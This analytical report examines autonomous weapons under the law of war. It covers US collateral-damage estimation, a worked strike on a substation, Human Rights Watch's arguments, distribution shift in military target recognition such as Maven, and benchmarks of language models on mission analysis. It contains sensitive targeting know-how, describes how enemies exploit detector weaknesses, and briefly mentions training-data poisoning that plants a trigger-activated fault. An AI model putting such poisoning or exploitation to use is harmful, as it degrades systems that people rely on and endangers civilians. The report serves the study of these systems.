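The Pentagon's Law of War Manual is narrower and excludes "remote" harms, on the grounds that they are hard to predict, partly because other people's actions may prevent or worsen them, and that the side controlling the population has the main responsibility for protecting it. Under the manual, an attacker should still count patients who would die very soon after a strike on a power plant because a connected hospital lost electricity. Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual* lists the treatment of direct and indirect harm among the parts that the Pentagon could revise. The Pentagon has changed the manual on related points before, removing passages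 which indicated that commanders need not count civilians inside or close to a military target, Just Security reported.

If, as the manual's first reason holds, the law excuses attackers from predicting remote harm because prediction is hard, then a machine that cannot make those predictions is no worse off than a human commander under that part of the rule.

The treaty's list of harms does not include strategic effects. A commander who foresees that a lawful strike will turn a town against the army has an excellent reason to call it off, but that reason does not come from the proportionality rule. Military procedure sometimes takes such effects into account. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to US forces, commanders label a target "sensitive" if the likely political consequences exceed a set threshold, and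 the decision then goes through a special review. As a matter of law, premise (1) is therefore true only of civilian harm, though as a matter of good generalship it is also true of strategic effects.

### How armed forces estimate civilian harm

The same instruction describes in detail the American method as of December 2015. Before any strike, somebody must answer five questions. Has anyone positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected buildings or environmental hazards within range of the weapon? Would a different weapon or a different way of using it spare them? If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure? Is that excessive, and does a more senior commander need to decide?

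Analysts work through these questions in five levels, and stop as soon as the estimate is low enough:

1. They confirm that somebody has identified the target, then mark out a danger zone using a single radius large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. If they find no civilian object or other hazard in the zone, the estimate is "low".
2. If there is one, they try the smaller radius for precision-guided weapons.
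3. They then try the radius for a particular warhead and fuse.
4. Next they generally restrict the weapon to exploding underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments, and measure only the distance at which blast damages buildings.
5. If civilians are still within range, they estimate casualties.

In the first three levels, the radius marks the distance at which a person standing in the open in a summer-weight uniform has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound, so "low" does not mean zero.

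The casualty estimate at the fifth level is a multiplication:

casualties = floor area × share of the building within the radius × people per unit of floor area × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25, depending on the type of building, the weapon and the fuse. The population figures come from Oak Ridge National Laboratory tables, which give separate values for day and night. In 2015 analysts compared the casualty estimate with a cut-off set by the rules for the operation, and if the estimate was higher, the decision went up the chain of command. The Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that such a number at least forces people to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

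Software can do this arithmetic, none of which needs common sense. The Joint Chiefs warn commanders not to mistake the estimates for "ground truth" and call them "perishable". France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), similarly treats the method as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework".

The American method leaves out weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions, such as those from an ammunition store next to the target. It also leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. But an analyst who knew the timetable could predict a regular bus. Analysts can find such cases by studying the daily routine around a target, but only if somebody thinks to look.

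The multiplication has no term for people outside the radius who lose their electricity. For bombs, analysts add separate estimates for toxic plumes, flooding and radioactive releases. They also have to flag any strike that would have widespread, long-term or severe effects on civilian health, which a conscientious analyst might take to include a blackout. For cyber and other information operations, the instruction warns of "cascading collateral effects" where soldiers and civilians share a network, but states that no joint method exists for estimating them.

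The later questions also all depend on the answer to the first. According to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. In those cases even an excellent blast estimate does little good, because it describes an attack on the wrong target.

### A strike on a substation

Suppose an electrical substation supplies an enemy air-defence command post, a hospital and the pump that provides a town's drinking water. Supplying the command post makes the substation a possible military objective. Article 54 prohibits disabling drinking water installations in order to deny civilians water, but that is not the attacker's purpose here, so the strike's legality depends on proportionality and precautions.

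To decide, the staff need at least the following estimates.

| What the staff need to estimate | What supplies it |
|---|---|
| How far blast and fragments will reach | Physics |
| How many people are in the control building and the nearby flats at night | Population database |
| Which lines will lose power | Physics, given a map of the grid |
| How many people depend on the pump | Population database, given a map of the water mains |
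| How many patients need powered equipment, and how long the hospital's generator will run | Cross-domain reasoning (medicine, hospital management) |
| Whether fuel lorries can reach the hospital | Cross-domain reasoning (roads, fighting, local politics) |
| How long repairs will take | Cross-domain reasoning (engineering, trade in spare parts, safety of crews) |
| What people will drink when the taps run dry, and how many will fall ill | Cross-domain reasoning (public health, local habits) |
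| How long the command post will be without power | Cross-domain reasoning (enemy equipment and supply) |
| Whether the enemy will retaliate against the attacker's own grid | Cross-domain reasoning, outside the proportionality rule |
| Whether the civilian harm is excessive | None of these, because it is a judgement of value |

An example with invented numbers shows how much the estimate depends on the lower rows. Suppose the control building has 3,000 square feet of floor, all of it within the radius, with one person per 1,000 square feet at night. It serves both military and civilian purposes, so the casualty factor is 1.0 and the estimate is three casualties. The flats have 12,000 square feet, a quarter of it within the radius, with four people per 1,000 square feet and a factor of 0.25. That adds three casualties, so the standard method gives a total of six.

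Suppose that thirty patients need powered equipment and that half would die if the hospital lost all power. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the generator runs dry before engineers restore the supply, the expected number of deaths is 1.5. If fighting has closed the road and the chance is 80 per cent, the expected number is 12. Suppose also that 40,000 people depend on the pump for clean water. Losing it would kill four of them if the death rate were one in 10,000, and forty if it were one in 1,000.

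The total is therefore between 11.5 and 58, though this is rough because it adds deaths to the first six casualties, who may include wounded. Those six are the same at both ends of the range, so a perfect model of the explosion would not narrow it, but calling someone who knew the state of the road might.

This example is about as favourable to premise (1) as any could be. In a town with gravity-fed water and a well-stocked hospital, six might be nearly the whole total. A warship far out at sea does not supply power to a hospital. How much foresight an attack needs depends on what the target is connected to, so the premise holds more fully for substations, bridges and telephone exchanges than for an isolated missile battery.

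The right-hand column can change, too. Once somebody has recorded the generator's fuel capacity, a later planner can look it up, and a program can do so faster. The Pentagon has apparently begun work of this kind. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes an official report that credits the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence with developing a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant. The assistant reportedly cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified this, and the paper points out that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. The centre's staff fell from about forty to nine during 2025, so there may be few people to keep such records current.

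Shoker and Dorsey also argue that the legal duty to take precautions extends to whatever is feasible, so an armed force with software that can check which hospitals a substation feeds may be at fault for not checking. Better machines could therefore raise the standard of foresight that the law requires of their owners.

Records go out of date, though. If the hospital took in forty patients last week from another that had closed, its entry is now wrong but looks the same as a correct one.

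Foreseeing the harm also gives the planner options besides approving or refusing the attack. The staff might warn the hospital, attack only the line to the command post, or use a weapon that interrupts the current for a few hours without destroying the transformers. Finding such alternatives takes the same knowledge as estimating the harm, and a planner who never thought of the hospital would have no reason to look for them.

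### Human Rights Watch's argument

Human Rights Watch thinks autonomous weapons would be unlikely to comply reliably with these rules. It argues this separately for distinction and proportionality.

An attacker often has to judge what a person intends in order to tell a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. Human Rights Watch argues that this requires interpreting tone of voice, facial expression and body language in context. In its view, people can do this because they can identify with other people, while machines "must be programmed in advance" and cannot handle behaviour that nobody foresaw.

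The point about programming is out of date, since developers of machine-learning systems do not write out a response to every gesture. The rest of the argument applies well to a soldier at a checkpoint, much less to a drone crew, who cannot hear tone of voice or see much of a face, and not at all to a strike on a substation. It therefore supports keeping machines out of decisions about individual people at close range, but not a ban on the whole class of weapon.

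On proportionality, Human Rights Watch argues that estimating civilian harm requires knowing the status of everyone and everything around the target, that military advantage depends on context, and that no programmer could anticipate every contingency. It adds that even a machine that had both estimates probably could not weigh them against each other, because reasonableness involves ethical judgement. The report cites Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, who wrote in 2013 that proportionality needs "distinctively human judgement", and the ICRC, which considers such decisions above all a matter of "common sense and good faith".

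The first two claims correspond to the cross-domain rows of the substation table. They are claims about ability, which better systems could in principle overturn. How well language models do on tests of legal judgement is also an empirical question. The third claim also involves an ethical choice. Even two opponents of a ban, quoted by Human Rights Watch, call proportionality partly a technical issue of measuring predicted harm and partly "an ethical issue of attaching weights to the variables at stake". A program can apply a weight, but someone has to choose it, and most armies would not want a software contractor to decide how many patients' deaths would be acceptable in an attack on a command post.

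### Judging before launch

Defenders of autonomous weapons can accept nearly all of this and reply that the weapon doesn't need to make the judgement. On their view, the law requires that an attack's expected harm not be excessive, but it doesn't require a human to judge this at the moment of impact, so a commander can decide before launch that a strike is proportionate and then send a weapon to carry it out.

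The word "result" could mislead, because the rule is about expectations, not outcomes. Using a machine that happened to hit only lawful targets would not satisfy Article 57 if nobody had grounds to expect this beforehand. Somebody must have made a reasonable assessment, but that can be the commander. This fits the wording of Article 57, which places the duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The commander can also supply the common sense and good faith that the ICRC refers to.

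The reply works for the substation because the building doesn't move. Finding out about the pump, the generator and the road takes hours or days, so planners have to do it before launch whether or not the weapon is autonomous. After launch, the weapon only has to find the transformers.

Human Rights Watch answers that proportionality depends on conditions at the time of the attack, and that deciding to deploy a weapon "is not equivalent to the decision to attack". How serious this is depends largely on how long the weapon is out of human hands. Suppose something happens on average once every ten hours that would make the strike unlawful, such as a convoy of refugees stopping beside the target. If such events are equally likely at any moment, the chance of at least one during *t* hours is

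1 − e^(−t/10)

The chance that the commander's judgement will be out of date at some point during the flight is then about 1.7 per cent for a missile that flies for ten minutes, and about 63 per cent for a weapon that circles for ten hours looking for a target. Commanders already accept the smaller risk with ordinary missiles, many of which nobody can recall, so it would be odd to treat it as a problem specific to autonomous weapons. The limits on area and duration in the UN draft would reduce the risk without improving the machine's judgement.

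Human Rights Watch doubts that armed forces would keep to such limits. Defenders of cluster munitions once gave the example of a lawful strike on a lone military target in an empty desert, but forces later used the weapons widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. That is a good reason to distrust assurances about future use, but it does not show that the limited use would be unlawful.

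The argument that people can make the necessary judgements in advance is weakest against the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Under Article 57, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. Unlike the planning duties, this one does not specify who must carry it out. If the problem must be apparent to the commander, an army could escape the duty by using weapons that no one can watch, which is hard to reconcile with the article's demand for "constant care". If detection by the weapon's own sensors counts, the machine must be able to recognise either problem.

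For some changes that is plausible. Engineers could build a weapon to abort if any vehicle enters the danger zone, and it might notice one sooner than a tired operator would. But suppose that, an hour after launch, the enemy moves the command post to another valley, which removes the military advantage, or the hospital's generator breaks down, which multiplies the expected deaths. In either case the weapon's camera still shows the same transformers behind the same fence. An officer at headquarters might learn of the change from a radio intercept or a call from an aid agency, and could still stop the attack if the weapon had a working link and someone remembered that it was in the air.

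## Distribution shift and brittleness in machine perception

In the substation example, the weapon's only job after launch was to find the transformers. Critics doubt that a learned system can do even that reliably once conditions differ from those in its training. This is the brittleness half of premise (3). The usual cause is distribution shift, the mismatch between training data and real use. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) found the same problem beyond camera-based systems, in software that detects network intrusions and identifies malware.

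### Three kinds of shift

A vehicle detector takes an input *X*, such as an image, and guesses a label *Y*, such as "launcher" or "truck". The joint distribution P(*X*, *Y*) gives the probability of every combination of image and correct label. A test score is a fair forecast of performance only if the test images and the images in use come from the same joint distribution. Distribution shift means that they do not:

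P_training(*X*, *Y*) ≠ P_use(*X*, *Y*)

A joint distribution splits into two factors, and there are two ways to split it:

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*Y* | *X*) × P(*X*) = P(*X* | *Y*) × P(*Y*)

P(*Y* | *X*) is the probability of a label given the image, and P(*X* | *Y*) is the probability of an image given the label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on educational software, gives the standard definitions, which classify shifts by the factor that changes.

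In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for any given image stays the same, so a tank in snow should still be labelled a tank. A detector might, for example, label 98 per cent of desert images correctly but only 68 per cent of snow images.

| Mix of images | Calculation | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% desert, 10% snow | 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 | 95% |
| 10% desert, 90% snow | 0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × 68 | 71% |

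Both rows describe the same detector. An army that bought it because of the 95 per cent figure and then fought a winter campaign would see errors rise from one image in twenty to more than one in four. Publishing the desert and snow figures separately would have warned the buyer, but only because somebody had tested the detector in snow. There would be no separate figure for fog if the test set contained no foggy images.

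Label shift is a change in base rates, as when launchers look just as they did in training but are rarer. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles, and 10,000 vehicles pass under it.

| | Half are launchers | 1 in 100 is a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers present | 5,000 | 100 |
| Launchers flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 250 | 495 |
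| Share of alerts that are right | about 95% | about 15% |

Developers have a good reason to train on balanced samples, since a sample with 1 launcher in 100 would contain very few launchers to learn from. Medical researchers also use balanced samples. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a study with equal numbers of healthy and infected people, the results of which are then applied to the general population.

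If the army knows the true base rate, it can use Bayes' rule to correct the figure on the operator's screen from 95 to 15 per cent, but five alerts in six will still be wrong. To make 95 per cent of them right again, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. The army may also not know the base rate, because the number of enemy launchers on a given road is one of the things it wants the detector to help find out.

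In concept shift, the correct label for the same image changes. If the army uses a bus on Monday and returns it to civilian use by Wednesday, the correct label for identical pictures of it changes from "military transport" to "civilian bus". *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because the link between input and label is what the model learned. A careful designer would have the detector output only "bus" and leave its military status to somebody else. That removes the shift from the detector, but the person deciding on the strike still has to account for it.

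*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states that no method can meaningfully predict the labels in new data without some assumption about the nature of the shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) aims to bound a model's error in new conditions by its error in the old ones plus a measure of how far the two differ. Calculating that measure requires considerable knowledge of the new conditions, but an army may have no data from them until the fighting starts.

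### Learning the ground instead of the vehicle

A detector can also score well by relying on cues other than the target. Researchers have tested radar recognition for more than 25 years on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and modern networks classify about 99 per cent of the images correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of each image, including the vehicle, leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the correct vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

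It could do so because the ground around each type of vehicle looks much the same in the training images as in the test images. This is shortcut learning, in which a network uses whatever separates the classes in its training data, whether or not it relates to the object. Researchers have known about this shortcut since 2004, and MSTAR is still in use.

ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger set, contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya's network classified 63 per cent of images correctly with the vehicle blanked out, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. He then trained networks on two simple scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones. Accuracy fell from 97 per cent on held-out images of the training scenes to 23 per cent on the new scenes.

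The shortcut explains only part of that fall. When Shaya hid the background instead, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 31 per cent, so the old background cues had been doing harm, but most of the loss remained. (His "vehicle only" images showed a square considerably larger than the typical vehicle, so some ground was still visible.)

### Confidence and the Air Force test

A system that fails in snow would be much less dangerous if its confidence fell in snow too. Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated detector gives 90 per cent confidence to a thousand answers, about 900 of them are correct. Distribution shift can ruin calibration even when the images themselves look the same. The launcher detector's alerts should carry 95 per cent confidence in the balanced sample, but only 15 per cent on the real road, where launchers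 are rarer.

Unfamiliar objects cause a different problem. A classifier typically converts its raw scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the classes on its list. If an image shows a vehicle that isn't on the list, the classifier still divides 100 per cent among the listed classes, and one of them may get nearly all of it.

The best-known military example comes from an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. Major General Daniel Simpson described the test in 2021, and Defense One reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but was 90 per cent confident. Simpson called it "confidently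 wrong" and blamed the training data.

If individual answers typically carried 90 per cent confidence, a commander would have expected about ten errors in a hundred but got seventy-five. Sending every answer below 80 per cent confidence to a human analyst would then have caught very few of those errors.

The test is weak evidence for any broader conclusion because it is five years old and involved one experimental program, for which Simpson gave only a rough accuracy figure. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change caused the poor performance.

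### Project Maven's figures

The most quoted comparison of people and machines comes from Project Maven. York (2024), citing Bloomberg in the Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow. The newsletter item *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 84 and 60 per cent figures, but for "objects" in general, and says the human analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In 2026 Air Force Times repeated both figures and gave Maven's accuracy as "below 30%" in bad weather or poor visibility, attributing the numbers to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

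All three accounts rely on Bloomberg's reporting, so their agreement confirms what Bloomberg reported but is not independent evidence that the figures are right. They also differ over whether the test covered tanks or objects of all kinds. More importantly, none gives a score for people in snow. An analyst looking at a white tank on a white field through cloud might also score well below 84 per cent. The figures support the claim that people beat Maven overall in that test and that Maven did much worse in snow, but they cannot show brittleness, which would mean that snow reduced Maven's accuracy more than people's.

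Katrina Manson, who covers the Pentagon's use of AI for Bloomberg and has written a book on Maven, told The Wire China in 2026 that the project's staff had struggled to measure accuracy, partly because they had no baseline for human performance. By her account, early Maven algorithms were trained on drone footage from the Middle East. Once they worked well enough in desert conditions, the team tried them in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different, and accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow, and they could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing battle damage.

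After the scores collapsed, American staff collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the software companies retrain the algorithms. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss retraining that took place overnight. Scores began to climb again, though Manson told The Wire China that this took time. According to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, by May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing the Ukrainians "points of interest" found with Maven's help, with a record of 267 in one day.

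Maven could be useful even in its early days, despite its low accuracy. In Somalia, Kraus writes, more than half of its detections were wrong, but during a live raid it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. An alert with that error rate can be worth having if an analyst can dismiss it in two seconds, but not if it triggers a weapon directly.

### Newer results

Recognition has improved since 2022, but tests from 2025 and 2026 still show large losses when conditions change.

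Radar is especially sensitive to viewing angle. A vehicle's radar image consists largely of strong reflections from particular parts of it, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that a fairly small change in angle can alter which parts dominate. In Shaya's tests, networks trained at one downward-looking angle scored 83 to 89 per cent at that angle. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent when it was 30 degrees away and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away.

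He also tested the effect of gaps in an army's reference library. At a 45-degree gap, the networks correctly identified 22 per cent of vehicles when no type had training images at the new angle. When most types had such images but a few did not, accuracy on those few fell to 9 per cent, because the networks mostly misclassified them as types that had training images at that angle. Improving a library can therefore make results worse for the vehicles still missing from it, which for most armies are likely to be the enemy's newest.

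Shaya is the study's only author, his angle tests allowed only 230 images per vehicle type, and telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling a tank from a bus. His percentages are best read as evidence of how steeply performance falls, because a fielded system could well start from a higher level.

*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) reports tests of detectors from a widely used family, trained on public collections of thermal images. The best set-up missed over 40 per cent of the drones. Misses were most common when the drone was very small, when buildings cluttered the background, and at thermal crossover, when the drone and its background are at about the same temperature. The choice of training data mattered more than the size or generation of the detector. A detector trained on one collection could cope with a second, even when a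 detector trained on the second failed on the first.

These detectors judged each image separately. A system that tracks an object across frames has more information and could miss fewer drones, although it still needs a single-image detection to start tracking. Some infrared recordings also have timestamps and aiming marks burned into the picture, and Lenhard and colleagues warn that detectors may use these as shortcuts too.

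In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, a collaboration that included the US Army Research Laboratory, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) report that vehicle detectors trained on ordinary aerial images from one region fail to generalise well to others, because roads, town layouts, vehicle types and lighting vary. They studied this with new sets of images from New Zealand and Utah. Both places are at peace and have excellent roads, so the images do not show wartime conditions.

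A model's score also depends on what the test counts as a correct answer. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluates publicly available models on new military imagery, and merges tanks, trucks, cars and buses into a single class, "vehicle", so that it can include models trained on civilian data. This is a sensible way to compare detectors, but a model could score 100 per cent on such a test without being able to tell a tank from a bus, which the duty of distinction requires.

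### Why war makes it worse

A company building a self-driving car can photograph as many pedestrians as it likes. Defense One pointed out that pictures of Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles from every angle and in all weathers are much harder to get. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) has a training set of real photographs that covers 15 types of military vehicle, with 24 pictures of each. One of the collections Lenhard and colleagues used has over 124,000 training images of drones.

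Labelling is another bottleneck. Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services, Manson told The Wire China, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. One US agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

War also produces objects that nobody has photographed before. Crews bolt improvised armour to their vehicles, and explosions blow off turrets. Smoke and dust change the picture from minute to minute. Some changes, such as dirt building up on a lens, happen too slowly for anyone to notice. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) adds that even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data. Manson says in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that spray on the lens of a small drone boat could sometimes stop an algorithm from tracking a ship.

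An enemy, unlike the weather, will try to find out where a detector is weakest. In the desert and snow example, an enemy free to choose would operate only in snow, so the figure to plan with would be 68 per cent rather than either average. Camouflage and decoys are much older than machine learning. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company makes semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times in 2026, in the article that Air Force Times carried, that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because they were camouflaged. He thought it was effective in massive offensives, where targets are in the open. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but he sells the product, so he had little reason to understate its performance.

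Machine learning gives opponents new ways to attack a system. An opponent with access to the training data can tamper with it, and may be able to plant a fault that appears only in response to a chosen signal. The National Academies committee judged that testing for every possible signal was intractable, and recommended protecting the training data and monitoring the system while it runs.

### How far engineering can fix it

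Defenders of these systems reply that brittleness is an ordinary engineering problem, like the early unreliability of radios and jet engines, which engineers fixed. There is considerable evidence for this view, though it is stronger for some remedies than for others.

Collecting data from the new conditions works best. It brought Maven's scores back up in Ukraine, and this is consistent with the finding by Lenhard and colleagues that training data matter more than the choice of detector. Adding variety alone helps less. Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and spread them over one, two or three angles. At 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, the average stayed between 56 and 58 per cent, because performance depended on that distance. For small infrared targets, *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) combined training data from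 several sources with a new method and improved the overlap between predicted and true outlines by about 8 per cent, a useful gain but much smaller than the losses that shifts can cause.

New data arrive after the conditions have changed. An army can photograph its own vehicles in snow years in advance, but not a weapon that the enemy has kept hidden. Steier and colleagues suggest estimating how quickly a system's performance decays and giving the system a shelf life, after which its owner retrains it completely. But they also note that if only recent data are useful, there are fewer data to train on.

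Synthetic data, meaning artificial or artificially altered images, can fill some gaps before the fighting starts. Fang and colleagues generated aerial images to resemble the new region and improved detection scores by 4 to 23 per cent over training on the original region alone. Results elsewhere are less consistent. *Thermal-Det* (2026) describes a detector trained without human labels on real thermal images. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.511 on one collection of real images and 0.100 on another. A rival model scored 0.102 on the second collection, so those images were probably hard. Synthetic images are also limited by what their makers know. Someone who has seen a tank in a desert can produce a convincing image of it in snow, but can't accurately depict a vehicle whose shape is secret.

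In radar, larger models pretrained on many images have so far given discouraging results. Shaya tested SARATR-X, which had trained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched his ordinary network on the standard tests but relied slightly more on the background, and it scored 17 per cent on the new scenes, where the ordinary network scored 23. He warns against giving that ranking much weight, since other researchers found the reverse order, but neither network solved the problem. In infrared, developers usually take a model trained on colour photographs and adjust it with thermal images. *WiSE-OD* (2025) reports that this gives strong results on familiar images but often weakens performance on unfamiliar ones, and proposes two ways to improve robustness without extra training.

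A decoy that fools a camera may give off no heat, so adding a thermal sensor could expose it. In *Artificial Intelligence: Too Fragile to Fight?*, an essay in a US naval journal, the computer scientists Jatho and Kroll (2022) accept that extra sensors complicate a deceiver's task, but argue that each one also gives the deceiver another input to manipulate. They regard the net effect as an open question.

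A more modest approach is to accept that the system will sometimes fail and alert someone when it might. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) covers software for recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data. A simple version compares batches of data, and Steier and colleagues recommend standard statistical tests for this. Such a test can show an army that this month's images differ from last year's, but it can't identify which images will produce a wrong answer. For single images, the National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that AI models could not robustly detect when an input was outside their training.

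Two gaps would remain even if these methods became excellent. The first is deception, which is often meant to make a target look ordinary. A launcher that resembles a farm building produces an image with nothing unusual about it, and a good decoy produces an image of a familiar target. The second is concept shift, which doesn't change the image. Monday's bus and Wednesday's bus look the same, so a monitor that checks only whether images are unfamiliar would miss the shift.

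Abstention goes further by having the system decline to answer when it is unsure. Suppose the detector in the first example could recognise snow perfectly and refused to label any snow image. It would be 98 per cent accurate on the images it did label, wherever it was used. In the winter campaign, however, it would label only 100 of every 1,000 images and pass the other 900 to analysts. Abstention would have made the system safe, but the army would have lost most of its help. Abstention also works only if the system's confidence drops when its accuracy does, and in the Air Force test confidence did not drop.

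Engineers can repair a distribution shift that somebody has noticed and has data on, sometimes within days. They can't yet promise that a system will work, or that it will reliably signal when it is failing, in conditions nobody anticipated. How much this matters depends on the task. In Hendrix's interview, Manson said people had often told her that an algorithm's miss hits water at sea but civilians in a city, and that the United States would accept more risk at sea.

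### Whether brittleness is a lack of common sense

Everyday knowledge would not have helped Shaya's networks. Nobody can work out from familiarity with trucks what a truck's radar reflections look like from 45 degrees higher up, and a sensible person with no radar training would do very badly on his tests. This kind of recognition is closer to expertise than to common sense, so the Air Force test doesn't support critics who cite it as evidence that machines lack common sense.

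Some failures involve both faults. A person who has only seen intact tanks can usually recognise one without its turret, and will also conclude that something has blown it off, because people know what explosions do to machinery. Maven's algorithms needed new pictures to recognise such tanks. Jatho and Kroll argue more broadly that human and machine recognition are different tasks, since a person identifying a target also works out why that part of the scene might be a target at all. They add that people cope far better with dirt on the lens or missing parts of an image, and that training a model to handle one kind of distortion doesn't help it with others. People also know that a wet lens makes a picture untrustworthy, and a well-calibrated system would need roughly this everyday knowledge.

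The analyst watching the bus relied on its route, hour and stops, and Shaya's networks relied on the surroundings of the vehicles. Using context was reasonable in both cases, but the analyst knew why the route was evidence and would have stopped trusting it on hearing that the army had begun to copy the timetable. The networks' shortcut was a correlation between a patch of ground and a type of truck, with no reason behind it, and they kept using it in places where it no longer held. Hiding the background from a detector removes the bad cue but also the good ones.

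The two faults also need different remedies. Training a detector on more images from more angles will make it less brittle but will not give it facts about timetables. A language model given the detector's output might supply those facts, but it could not recover a launcher that the detector had missed, and it would have to identify, without prompting, that something was missing. Wartime misidentifications, including those by Patriot missile batteries in 2003, have often had several causes, so an army that fixes one fault should expect the other to remain.

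## Planning and language models tested on military judgement

Language models are broader than a vehicle detector, but premise (3) could still hold for them if they fail to raise relevant considerations or if their answers change when the facts stay the same. General reasoning benchmarks don't rule out either possibility, and several groups have tested models directly on military problems.

### What models leave out of a plan

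The most detailed of these tests is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a defence supplier. It tests language models on mission analysis, the step of US military planning in which a staff reads all the available information and states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The staff lists its tasks, the limits on the operation, its assumptions, the risks, and what the commander still needs to find out. A mistake at this step carries through to all later steps, including the choice of targets.

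Experts wrote a packet of ten to twelve documents for each of ten fictional crises. In one crisis, the US president has declared a no-fly zone off Cuba to protect civilians, after Russia and China vetoed a UN mandate. The staff must also prepare for regime change without letting those plans influence the protective operation. Some reports in the packets are unconfirmed, and some figures conflict. Each model received the whole packet and a list of twelve steps to cover, and could use up to 3,000 words for its brief.

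The experts also wrote 1,257 yes-or-no items for marking the briefs. Of these, 1,100 are points that a good brief should make, and 157 are mistakes that it should avoid, such as presenting a moderately confident attribution as confirmed. Another language model, GPT-5.6, did the marking. Each point carries a weight of 9, 5 or 2, and each mistake a weight of 9 or 5:

score = (weight of points made − weight of mistakes made) ÷ total weight of points

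Suppose a scenario had three points, worth 9, 5 and 2, and one possible mistake with a penalty of 9. A brief with all three points and the mistake would score (16 − 9) ÷ 16, or 0.44. A brief with only the most important point and no mistake would score higher, at 9 ÷ 16, or 0.56.

The best of the 20 models, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 0.57 on this scale and got 62 per cent of the items right, including credit for mistakes it avoided. It made 59 per cent of the points it should have made.

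The main comparison covered sixteen models, and their success depended heavily on how directly the documents stated the answer. They made 58 per cent of the points that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent of those that required combining several facts, and 33 per cent of those that no document stated and a planner had to infer. They were best at restating the limits on the operation, at 72 per cent, and worst at listing what the commander still needed to find out, at 31 per cent. That weakness is worrying for targeting, because the analyst watching the bus must first know what to check.

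Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the failures by keywords in the judge's explanations. Sixty per cent were plain omissions and under 2 per cent were incorrect or unsupported statements, though the keywords left 28 per cent unclassified. In a typical example, one of Claude Opus 5's briefs on the Cuban crisis listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for releasing evidence of the killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. Dennett's first robot made the same kind of mistake when it knew the bomb was on the wagon but didn't realise that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb too.

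The models also made about four of the listed mistakes per brief. They were especially prone to treating unconfirmed reports as facts. In targeting, a model that makes this mistake would take a report that a bus may be carrying soldiers as confirmation that it is.

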